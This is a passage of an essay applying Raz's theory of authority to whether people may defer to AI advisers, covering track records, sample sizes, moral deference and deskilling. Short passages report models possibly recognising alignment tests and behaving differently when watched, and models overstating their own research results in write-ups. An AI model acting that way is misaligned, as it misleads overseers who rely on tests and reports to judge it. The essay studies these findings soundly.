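This is a sensible way to decide how a chatbot should behave among people who disagree about how to live, because they can often still agree on what a good doctor or financial adviser does. But it doesn't settle when anyone should defer. A good mountain guide refuses to lead a client up in a storm, even if the client accepts the risk, partly because other people would have to rescue them. She has done her job properly, but whether she has also served the client's reasons depends on what reasons are. On Raz's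 view, the rescuers' safety gives the client a reason to stay down, while on Williams's it does so only if the client cares about the rescuers, or would if he thought about it.

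## How one could know that an AI system is the better judge

A client may agree with his mountain guide about what would serve him without knowing whether she is good at achieving it. Raz thinks such ignorance can undermine an authority's legitimacy. Under the knowability condition he added in 2006, an authority is legitimate only if its subjects could establish that it is, through an inquiry proportionate to the stakes.

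### An authority that nobody could recognise

Raz's argument, which Kirby quotes at length, starts from what authority is for.

1. The point of being under an authority is to conform better to reason.
2. People get that benefit by doing what the authority directs.
3. Special circumstances apart, they can do so reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what it has directed.
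4. If they can't form trustworthy beliefs that a body meets the conditions for legitimacy, their belief in its authority is haphazard, and they follow the right body only by luck.
5. So an authority that its subjects can't know to be legitimate can't do its job. Raz concludes that it has no authority at all, because "to exist authorities must be knowable".

Suppose ten AI systems give advice about medicines. One is never wrong, the other nine are worse than a careful reading of the leaflet, and nobody can find out which is which. A patient would do better by following the good system than by relying on herself, so it satisfies the normal justification thesis. On Raz's view it still has no authority over her, because she cannot know that it is the good one. If researchers identified it next year, it could gain authority then without having improved.

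Kirby reads Raz as treating authority as a device that people use to act better. On that reading, that result is less strange than it would be if authority were a kind of accuracy, because people can't use a guide they can't identify.

The patient needn't carry out the inquiry, as long as it would give her the knowledge if she did. The more she stands to gain by deferring, the more inquiry is justified. Kirby notes that Raz also lets people rely on testimony, and on their experience of particular events, even if they can't say exactly what convinced them. So the patient doesn't have to test a system herself if trustworthy people have tested it and she could find out what they learned.

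Philosophers set similar conditions for theoretical authority, which is the only kind most AI systems could have. Lange draws on Christoph Jäger's definition of a recognised authority. The authority must be much better placed than a particular person in some domain, and that person must correctly believe that it is able *and prepared* to help her. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) borrows Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be competent and show some sign of it that the inquirer can detect.

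### Placani's three doubts

In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) gives three reasons to doubt that people can know what Raz requires them to know.

Raz distinguishes between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to think that one is justified in acting as if it were true. Someone may believe that a tall ladder is stable but not accept this until she has checked, because a fall would be so bad. Conversely, a scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research without believing it. Placani uses this distinction to argue that Raz's conditions support only acceptance. If a man would do better by treating a body's directives as binding, he has a reason to act as if the body were legitimate, but that reason is not evidence that it is legitimate.

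This objection works only if legitimacy is something more than meeting Raz's conditions. On his account there is normally nothing more to it, so someone who knows that a body meets the conditions knows that it is legitimate. A reader who feels that something is still missing probably agrees with Darwall and Himma that doing better by obeying can't create a duty to obey. That is a problem with the conditions themselves, and more knowledge wouldn't solve it.

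Placani also argues that people can't always know whether the independence condition holds. She bases this on Raz's concession that the value of getting a decision right and the value of making it oneself may be incommensurable, and that it is then "undetermined" whether a person is subject to authority. She is right that people can't always know, but in such cases there seems to be no fact about whether the condition holds.

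The remaining doubt, about how anyone could know that an authority is the better judge, is the most serious one for AI. Placani imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants to know whether the board's rules help her do what she has reason to do needs some idea of what that is, and Raz never fully explains how anyone finds out. The pre-emption thesis makes this harder, because under it she should not act on the reasons she would have to examine.

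Raz can partly answer Placani's doubt, because the member may still think about the displaced reasons. She could obey the rules all summer and review them every winter. But a review needs results that people can recognise as good or bad. A biopsy can settle whether a mole was dangerous, whatever the doctor and the AI system thought, but a mountaineer has no such test for whether the summit was worth the risk. Placani's doubt is therefore weak when the facts eventually settle who was right, but it remains strong for disagreements about what matters.

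### Judging the judge

People who can't assess an expert's answer can still try to assess the expert. The American philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- the judgement of people qualified to assess experts, including formal credentials
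- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices can seldom follow the arguments well enough to be convinced by them. Goldman thinks they can sometimes learn from how a debate goes, for instance if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge. They are almost useless for judging AI systems, because a chatbot answers quickly and smoothly on nearly every subject, including those it gets wrong.

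Agreement among experts is useful as evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand followers agreeing with him adds no evidence beyond his own word. He proves the point with Bayes's theorem, under which evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

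In the mole example, the odds that the system's verdict is right are 9 to 1. Suppose a second system is equally accurate, makes its errors independently, and agrees with the first. Its agreement is nine times as likely if the first verdict is right as if it is wrong, so the odds rise to 81 to 1 and the doctor can be about 99 per cent confident, up from 90. If the second system is a copy of the first, it would agree whether or not the first was right, so her confidence should stay at 90 per cent. If it repeats 60 per cent of the first system's errors, her confidence should rise only to about 93 per cent.

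Developers train many AI systems on much the same text, and train some on other systems' answers. Someone who gets the same reply from three chatbots may therefore have learned little from the second and third, and she usually can't find out how much the chatbots' errors overlap.

An AI system's credentials are mainly its test results. But a medical degree is good evidence of many abilities that nobody tested, because people who can pass the exams usually have those abilities too. It is much less clear what else an AI system can do if it passes the same exams.

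Evidence about interests applies better to AI systems, though it is mostly evidence about the company behind the system. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers publish many of the test results for their own models, so customers have a similar reason to prefer independent tests.

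Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and explains how a novice can use them. In 2001 hardly anyone could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A novice who repeatedly sees an astronomer's predictions come true can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy.

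This works even better for AI systems, because researchers can run a system on thousands of old cases with known outcomes before anyone has to follow it, just as people test instruments. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that it is often better to treat it as an instrument when deciding whether to rely on it.

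Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that applying Goldman's tests takes expertise. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether her old ones needed replacing. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice and recovers doesn't know whether she would have recovered anyway. In lasting public disputes, such as the one over COVID lockdowns, even experts can't agree on how many lives past policies saved. Levy concludes that the tests only extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones. People who start by trusting the wrong sources go further wrong when they apply the tests.

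If that were true everywhere, it would be a problem for Raz. A patient may trust a system because her health service has tested it, and trust her health service because she was brought up to. Her trust in the system would then be partly haphazard in the sense that worried him. But Levy's best cases are disputes that have persisted because no result could settle them. A shopkeeper whose tax returns keep coming back with corrections is in a much better position, because she has results to go on.

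### How many cases a track record needs

Even with clear results, a track record has to be long. Suppose researchers compare a system with a group of doctors, giving each side its own separate cases. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference where there is none (the significance level), and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that exists (the power). If the true accuracies are *p* and *q*, each side needs roughly

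7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

cases, where 7.85 comes from those two percentages.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Cases needed on each side |
|---|---|
| **90% and 70%** | about 60 |
| **80% and 70%** | about 290 |
| **75% and 70%** | about 1,250 |
| **72% and 70%** | about 8,100 |

Giving both sides the same cases reduces the number each must judge if they tend to make the same mistakes. If a system that is right 75 per cent of the time and doctors who are right 70 per cent of the time disagree about only 15 cases in 100, about 470 shared cases are enough. If their errors are independent, sharing cases barely reduces the number.

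A skin clinic could collect 1,250 cases, but a person who faces one important decision a month would need more than a century to do so, and five years to collect even the 60 that reveal a huge difference. The smallest-class rule makes collecting enough cases harder, because it requires people to look at the parts of a domain separately. The shopkeeper has only ten foreign tax questions a year, so she would need more than four years to establish even her lead of 30 percentage points over the system by this standard. By then the developer would have replaced the system several times.

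If she must decide today, it is sensible for her to go with whichever has done better so far, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. But six cases are too few to give her the trustworthy belief that Raz's argument requires.

Halving a system's advantage halves what a user can gain from following it but, by the formula, roughly quadruples the number of cases she needs to detect that advantage. For one person acting alone, a slightly better judge will therefore often have no authority under Raz's condition, because the inquiry needed to identify it would be out of proportion to the gain. A hospital that assesses 100,000 moles a year can easily justify the study, since an advantage of five percentage points would give it 5,000 more correct answers a year. Its patients could then rely on the results if they have good reason to trust the hospital.

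Many personal decisions can't be scored as right or wrong. Someone who leaves a job on an AI system's advice never finds out how her life would have gone if she had stayed. Even if she is happy five years later, she can't score the advice as correct the way a clinic can score a diagnosis.

### Answers that need no trust

Some answers can be checked without knowing anything about who produced them. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

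A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Mathematicians still have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but they don't have to trust the AI agents that wrote the proof. A proof that passes is just as good if it comes from a system with a terrible record.

Most useful advice can be only partly checked. A lawyer can look up every case that a system cites, but she can't learn from them whether a judge will find the argument persuasive. A saver can check the arithmetic in a pension forecast, but not the assumption about what shares will earn over the next 30 years.

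When people can easily check every answer, they hardly need an authority, because the check gives them their own reason to believe the answer. Authority would be most useful where they can't check, but that is also where they have the most trouble knowing who deserves it. This problem is smallest where checking is possible but too much work to do every time. A clinic can't remove every mole, but it can remove a sample, see how often the system was right, and rely on it for similar moles. A system's success at proofs is much weaker evidence that it judges pensions well, and under the smallest-class rule the two can't be treated as one domain.

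### When test results mislead

A sample is a good guide only if the system behaves the same way outside it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test, which is a reason to doubt that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

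The fact that a model considered whether it was being tested doesn't prove that it acted any differently, and the finding matters less for accuracy than for conduct. A system that suspects a test can't produce correct diagnoses beyond its abilities, though it could perform below them. But it could be more careful, or more honest about its mistakes, than it would otherwise be. In terms of Jäger's definition, tests are better evidence that a system is *able* to help than that it is *prepared* to. Records from ordinary use, scored after the results are in, would provide evidence of both.

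A system's own account of its work can also mislead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which Epoch AI could tell because it had measured the gains. Someone who read only the write-ups would have overrated both models.

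### Whether people know when to rely on AI

Even if the published record is long, honest and relevant, users must still apply it to the answer in front of them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI system was the better judge and improve it when the person was. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the system is wrong.

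Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023. The systems have improved greatly since then, but later trials suggest that people have not improved as much at using them. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use. When given the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than the control group.

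Participants often left out important details, and the chatbots mixed good suggestions with bad ones. The models were from 2024, and a newer one might ask for the missing details. But the trial compared how well people do when they try to follow a system with how well they do otherwise, which is the comparison the normal justification thesis requires. The chatbots' score of 95 per cent on their own is almost no evidence about that comparison.

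Doctors can also rely too heavily on a system's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. One group saw unaltered advice, and the other saw advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. The trial was small, and the planted errors were far more common than a good system's would be. Still, many of the doctors failed to set bad advice aside, even though they were trained and working within their own profession.

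### Whether explanations help

An AI system's explanations may not help users tell its good answers from its bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations across the experiments they pooled. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people who answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made them rely more on the chatbot's answers, whether those were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

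*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. People judged better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that when chatbots display their reasoning step by step, users can come to see them as human-like and more knowledgeable, and so defer to them.

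In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira argues that people can often do without explanations. A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns. Most patients follow medical advice similarly, since they will never learn enough medicine to scrutinise it. Ferreira concludes that people should judge a process they can't understand by whether it achieves what they use it for, and thinks no other measure is available.

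This is good advice for the clinic, which can count its results. It helps much less with the decision to leave a job, where nobody can count them. There an explanation may be all a person has to go on, and it is useful to the extent that it contains something she can check for herself, such as a source, a sum, or a claim about her own life that she knows to be false.

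## Matters where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly

Even if the person thinking of leaving her job somehow knew that an AI system would choose better than she would, she might still have good reason to decide for herself. Raz's independence condition allows for this by limiting authority to matters where it is more important to act as reason requires than to decide without an authority's help. In an earlier version from 1989, which Specyal (2012) quotes in *Razian Authority and Law*, Raz said that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly.

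### Children and marriages

Raz gives two grounds for the condition, and the first is instrumental. Parents often know better than their children what the children should do, but they let them make some decisions so that they learn how. A girl who spends a month's pocket money on a toy that breaks the same afternoon has made a mistake her father could have prevented, but she may choose better next month. Raz says people need to become self-reliant because "often one has no one else to rely on".

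The second ground is constitutive, meaning that some goods exist only if people choose for themselves. Raz's example is marriage. If a woman wants a marriage of her own choosing, nobody can get it for her by choosing well. Her parents might pick a kinder man than she would have, and the marriage might be better in most respects, but it still wouldn't be one she had chosen. Writing in 2006, when automata made very few decisions for anyone, Raz adds that we are not fully ourselves if too many of our decisions come from "agents, automata, or superiors".

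AI weakens the first reason for deciding for oneself more than the second. People have less need to practise deciding without advice if a good adviser is always available, though a mother whose son asks her a hard question at dinner still has to answer it herself. To have a chosen marriage, people must still make the choice themselves, however good or plentiful the advice is.

Raz treats both grounds as reasons that people ought to satisfy, so the condition isn't an exception to the service conception. A father who picked every toy for his daughter would get her better toys, but he would stop her learning to choose, which she also has reason to do. These reasons need a condition of their own, presumably because no authority can satisfy them on a subject's behalf, however good its directives are.

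### Two objections

Raz considers the objection that the condition only restates the problem. Wolff asked when, if ever, people may let somebody else decide, and the answer "when getting it right matters more than deciding for oneself" seems to mean much the same as "when they may".

The objection fails because Raz gives two grounds for the condition, which people can apply by asking whether they will need the skill later and whether the thing they want includes having chosen it. A teenager has reason on both grounds to choose his own friends, but a patient has little reason on either to work out her own dose of antibiotics. Raz's grounds don't include a way to judge how much these considerations weigh, so they are much more useful in clear cases than in close ones.

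The other objection is that the value of deciding for oneself can't be compared with the value of deciding correctly. For example, there may be no way to say how much better a job would have to be to make up for not having chosen it. Raz admits that some cases have no answer, a concession Placani used against him. But other cases do have one, since almost anyone can see that a toddler shouldn't decide when to cross the road.

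In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz gives a test for distinguishing incommensurable options from tied ones. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other, and one could improve slightly without becoming better. Suppose a graduate would end up in a career that suits her 60 per cent of the time if she chose for herself, and 70 per cent of the time if she followed an AI system. She thinks neither course is better, all things considered. If the two were tied, an update that raised the system's figure to 72 per cent would make following it better. If they are incommensurable, the update may still leave neither course better, so a developer may not be able to gain authority over her through small improvements. A rise to 99 per cent might be enough to make following the system better.

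Raz's admission does little harm if the system only advises her, because she can reasonably follow the advice or decide for herself. It matters more when somebody claims a right to her obedience. A body can't truthfully tell her that she has a duty to obey if it is undetermined whether that body has authority over her.

Specyal raises a related difficulty about law. Raz thinks legal officials sincerely claim authority over every kind of behaviour, so officials who also accepted the independence condition would believe both that they may regulate everything and that they may not. Specyal proposes that officials give up the claim to authority over everything, and compares them to parents, who can have more authority over their children than any teacher or babysitter without regulating everything the children do. A legislature could likewise be the highest authority in a country without having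 a say over whom people marry.

### Being chosen, and choosing a career

Raz's two grounds cover several things that people get from deciding for themselves. They get practice at deciding, can express what they care about, take responsibility for the result, and may come to understand why it is right. Some decisions are also part of a relationship with someone else.

Self-expression and the relationship matter most in choosing a partner. Suppose a man tells his fiancée that an AI system rated her his best match out of 5,000 women, and that he proposed because its ratings are nearly always right. Even if the rating is correct, she has grounds for complaint, because she wanted him to choose her for what he saw in her. So part of the value of his deciding for himself belongs to her, and he can't give up that part just because he would be happy to defer.

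A career is a more mixed case. Whether hospitals will still need radiographers in 20 years is a question of fact, and the graduate loses nothing by taking somebody's word for it. But she partly discovers whether she would rather work with patients or with machines, and partly settles it by choosing. Raz holds that people help to create what is valuable for them by committing to it, so a career may suit her better because she picked it. Still, patients rarely care whether their radiographer chose the job freely, and someone who took it on her uncle's advice can commit to it later. She therefore gives up less by deferring about a career than about a husband, and a much better job could be worth that loss.

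### The apology

A man has told his parents something his sister asked him to keep secret. He asks a chatbot to write his apology, and it writes a better one than he could. The apology names the promise he broke, makes no excuses, and offers to put things right.

A good letter of apology would normally be evidence to the sister that her brother understands what he did, because he would probably have written a worse one if he didn't. But a chatbot can write an equally good letter whether or not he understands. If she knows a chatbot wrote it, she learns very little from it, and if she doesn't know, it may mislead her. The brother also understands no more than he did before if he never thinks about why he told their parents.

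People do send messages in this way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during about a week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks:

- that the user would come to believe something false
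- that she would adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of her own
- that she would hand over decisions or actions that ought to express her values

When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level.

Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and severe ratings for each of the other two risks occurred in between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. Risk was much more common than average in conversations about personal life. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and less than 1 per cent of those on software.

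All these figures are about what could go wrong. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, and people who regret a message don't necessarily go back and tell the chatbot. The classifiers also make mistakes, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

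Sharma and colleagues treat a message as disempowering only if it departs from the sender's values. By that standard, a chatbot that wrote exactly what the brother would have written has not disempowered him. They also don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and cite people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. The independence condition covers more than they measured, because even a perfect imitation of his apology would give his sister no sign that he had thought about her.

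### Taking a moral view on someone's word

A woman deciding whether to give up meat can ask a biologist whether animals suffer and believe the answer. But many people would find it odd if she asked a friend whether eating animals is wrong and believed the answer without hearing any reasons, which philosophers call moral deference.

Sarah McGrath wrote about the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and later presented it as a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts to discover. If there are such facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and asking those people about right and wrong should be as sensible as asking a geographer about rivers.

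Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, attributes the oddness to a lack of understanding. The woman may learn from her friend that eating meat is wrong, but she won't understand why. For Hills, understanding why means being able to explain the judgement in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases, such as leather or eggs. People usually have to develop these abilities by practice. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth.

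Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires them to defer. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to report employees for misconduct. He judges such cases correctly 60 per cent of the time, and an adviser would do so 90 per cent of the time. If he decides ten cases himself, he can expect to get three more wrong than if he deferred, and other people will bear the harm of those mistakes for the sake of his moral education. Enoch thinks deferring can even be admirable. He explains why it still seems odd by pointing to the emotions that go with moral judgements. We want the manager to care about the harm itself, and not only about the fact that something is wrong.

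Hills's and Enoch's positions are closer than they seem. Hills accepts that some people should simply find somebody who can tell them what to do. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have believed women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why. *testimony and moral understanding*, a 2013 blog post, makes the general point that relying on others can be less than ideal without being bad.

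In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen distinguishes forming a moral belief on someone's word from *keeping* it on that basis. If someone tells a man that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, he can reasonably believe it at first. If he still has no other reason to believe it 20 years later, something has gone wrong. By contrast, nobody would mind if he still took the same person's word for how far the foxes range. Knutzen concludes that there is a presumption against moral deference, which urgency or a lack of time to reflect can outweigh.

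This fits well with Raz's account, which is about how people act and leaves them free to think about the reasons a directive displaces. Because his mistakes would hurt his employees, the manager can follow the adviser today and keep working on the question until he understands the answer. The woman deciding about meat has longer to think, and deferring would make it easy for her never to think the question through.

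A better AI adviser would also help test one explanation of why moral deference seems odd. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, suggest that it seems suspicious because deferring to someone no better placed than oneself is suspicious. If so, moral deference should stop seeming odd once people are convinced that an AI system judges moral questions much better than they do. If Hills is right, some of the oddness should remain, since the system's verdict alone wouldn't give them understanding.

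Some people already ask for such verdicts. Sharma and colleagues describe long conversations in which Claude labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and the users accepted the labels without judging for themselves. The researchers found no signs that anyone had recognised a moral judgement as untrue to their own values, but people who adopt someone else's values may not notice that they have done so.

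### When the answer is not the point

AI systems' answers can be certain in mathematics, but mathematicians have recently argued about understanding. In September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They did so a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

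The medallists accept that AI systems can solve major problems, but they object that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a landmark because whoever solved it had almost certainly found new ideas, which others would then spend years discussing and simplifying. The medallists also point out that they often assign problems mainly to help students develop their skills. A supervisor who does this is much like Raz's parents, because she wants the student to practise and may not need the answer.

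Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with it in one of the responses. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they already do with human proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

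Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, disputes that mathematicians all share one aim. Some want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and seek understanding as a means. Gowers places himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, the same proof could give one mathematician what she wanted and another nothing she wanted, so the value of working something out oneself varies between people as well as subjects.

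Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that even people who only want useful answers need understanding, because without it they can't tell what they need to know. For example, a graduate who asks only which job pays best may get a correct answer when she should have started with a different question.

A person can still work out a proof for herself after someone else has found it, but she can't choose her own spouse once someone else has made the choice for her. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with a case that Euler had proved more than 200 years earlier, and although he failed, what he discovered while trying later helped him understand how sequences behave. He didn't know about Euler's proof, though, and a student who knows that a chatbot can show her the proof in seconds needs more patience than he did.

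### Answering for a decision

Responsibility is a separate reason to decide for oneself. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI decides exactly as human experts would. On this view, someone who faces a life sentence, or whose insurer won't pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Whoever hands over the decision also loses some dignity, because dignity depends partly on taking responsibility for oneself and one's society.

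Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens, but a similar argument applies within families. Suppose a daughter has to decide whether her mother, who has dementia, should move into a care home. The daughter could send the medical records to an AI system and do whatever it recommends, but her mother might well feel abandoned if she could understand what had happened.

But making a worse decision wouldn't show her mother more respect. If the system is right that her mother will fall again at home, the daughter can't justify ignoring its prediction by saying the decision was hers to make. The argument gives her reason to visit the home, think about what the move would mean for her mother, and be ready to explain herself to her brothers, but very little reason not to ask for the recommendation.

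A voter also answers for her decision, but one vote rarely changes a result. Choosing the better candidate therefore makes little practical difference to her, while whatever she gains from judging for herself doesn't depend on whether her vote is decisive. If she lets her brother tell her how to vote, he in effect has two votes. Something similar happens if she copies a chatbot's answer, and if millions of people did the same, it would also affect collective self-government.

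### How much help leaves the decision with the person

An AI system can give someone information, a shortlist, a recommendation, a draft or a finished decision. Each usually leaves the person less to do than the one before, but how much help she can accept and still be the one who decides depends on why it was worth deciding for herself.

| | Help that leaves the decision with the person | Help that takes it over |
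|---|---|---|
| **Partner** | Introductions, even from a very short shortlist | Picking the person, or writing one side of the courtship |
| **Career** | Facts, a shortlist, a recommendation with reasons | A choice she follows without knowing why |
| **Apology** | Questions about what he did, comments on his own draft | A finished text that he sends without thinking about the wrong |
| **Moral view** | Arguments, or a verdict that she goes on to examine | A verdict that she keeps for years on trust |
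| **Vote** | Facts about the candidates, a comparison with her views | A name |

A dating app that shows a woman five men out of 5,000 has already ruled out nearly everyone. Even so, if she gets to know one of the five and marries him for the qualities she finds in him, she has chosen him, just as she would have if a friend had introduced them. A career shortlist can do more damage, because a woman who would have loved teaching may never consider it if the list leaves it out.

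Sharma and colleagues' scale measures how much of their decision-making people hand over and how often. At the mild end, someone asks whether to send a message now but keeps the final say. At the severe end, someone hands over many decisions in many parts of their life. This is a sensible way to find people in trouble, but it would miss the brother if he used a chatbot only once, for the letter he most needed to write himself.

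A better test for a single decision is whether the person would have decided differently if she had cared about different things. The graduate passes if she rejects a recommendation to go into banking because she wants to live near her parents. She also passes if she accepts it after considering that wish, because she would have refused if living near them had mattered more to her. She fails if she would have accepted whatever the system recommended.

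An apology is also supposed to show that the brother understands what he did. If he can tell his sister face to face what he is sorry for, without looking at the letter again, he may have made the chatbot's words his own, but otherwise he has only delivered them.

It also helps if the graduate writes her own list of careers before asking the system for one. She can then compare the two lists to see what she missed, and she is less likely to overlook teaching because the system didn't suggest it.

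## Deference that weakens the ability to judge when to defer

The graduate chooses a career only a few times in her life, so she loses little practice by following a recommendation. Someone who defers on the same kind of question every working day may slowly lose the ability to answer it herself. The normal justification thesis compares how well a person does by following an authority with how well she would do alone, and deference can change that comparison if it makes her worse at managing alone.

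Suppose a vet reads X-rays of injured dogs correctly 80 per cent of the time. The AI system that came with her new scanner is right 75 per cent of the time, so it fails the test and she shouldn't defer to it. But she is busy, its readings appear before she has looked at the image, and she gets into the habit of accepting them. Two years later, her accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent. The system hasn't improved, but it now passes the test, and would still pass if its accuracy fell to 71 per cent. Someone who first applied the test now would conclude that she should defer, though the system is more accurate than she is only because she deferred when she shouldn't have.

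### Which ability to compare with

The result depends on whether one compares the system with the vet as she is now or as she would be after more training. Suppose a good course in radiology would raise her accuracy to 88 per cent.

| The vet's ability | X-rays right out of 100 | A system that gets 75 right |
|---|---|---|
| **As she is now** | 70 | Passes |
| **If she had kept practising** | 80 | Fails |
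| **If she trained further** | 88 | Fails |

For the dog being treated this afternoon, the right baseline is the vet's present ability. If she insists on her own reading because she used to be good at this, the dog is more likely to get the wrong treatment. But if present ability were the only baseline, an authority could pass the test by weakening the judgment of the people under it, as a ruler might by closing the schools. That would be as odd as letting a ruler pass just by issuing orders, which Raz doesn't allow.

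Comparing the vet's current ability with the ability she would have kept through practice shows how much she has lost. This matters if someone is responsible for the loss, such as an employer who told her to accept the AI's readings to save time. The ability she would have kept is hard to measure, though colleagues who kept practising are a reasonable guide. It also doesn't help the dog she is treating this afternoon, because she no longer has the ability that would have made her right 80 per cent of the time.

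If the test for authority used the judgment a person could reach with training, instead of the judgment she has now, most authority would lose its legitimacy. Almost any patient could judge medicines better after six years at medical school, but hardly any patient should conclude that she needn't follow a dosage limit today. Raz counts relief from the burden of inquiry among the things an authority can offer, so the time and effort of training must count against training as an alternative to deferring.

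None of these figures quite fits Raz's purpose, which is to help people do what they have reason to do. His wording doesn't limit the comparison to a single decision, so the vet can compare two ways of spending the next few years, starting from her present ability and including how practice would change it. Suppose she reads 100 X-rays a month, and reading them herself again would raise her accuracy steadily from 70 to 80 per cent over ten months. She would make about a dozen more mistakes than the system in the first five months, make up for them in the next five, and then get five more right every month. If she plans to retire in six months, she should keep deferring.

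Cyr lists the degradation of human capacities among his arguments against the normal justification thesis. But the thesis can account for lost accuracy if it is applied over a long enough period. People usually apply it to one decision at a time, and then even someone who follows it faithfully can go wrong. Suppose a newly qualified vet reads X-rays correctly 80 per cent of the time and has a system that is right 82 per cent of the time. She does better today by deferring. But if reading her own X-rays would bring her to 88 per cent over four years, she would average 84 per cent during that time, which is better than the system. If she always defers, she loses that improvement, even though none of her decisions looks wrong.

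### Polyps in Poland and Norway

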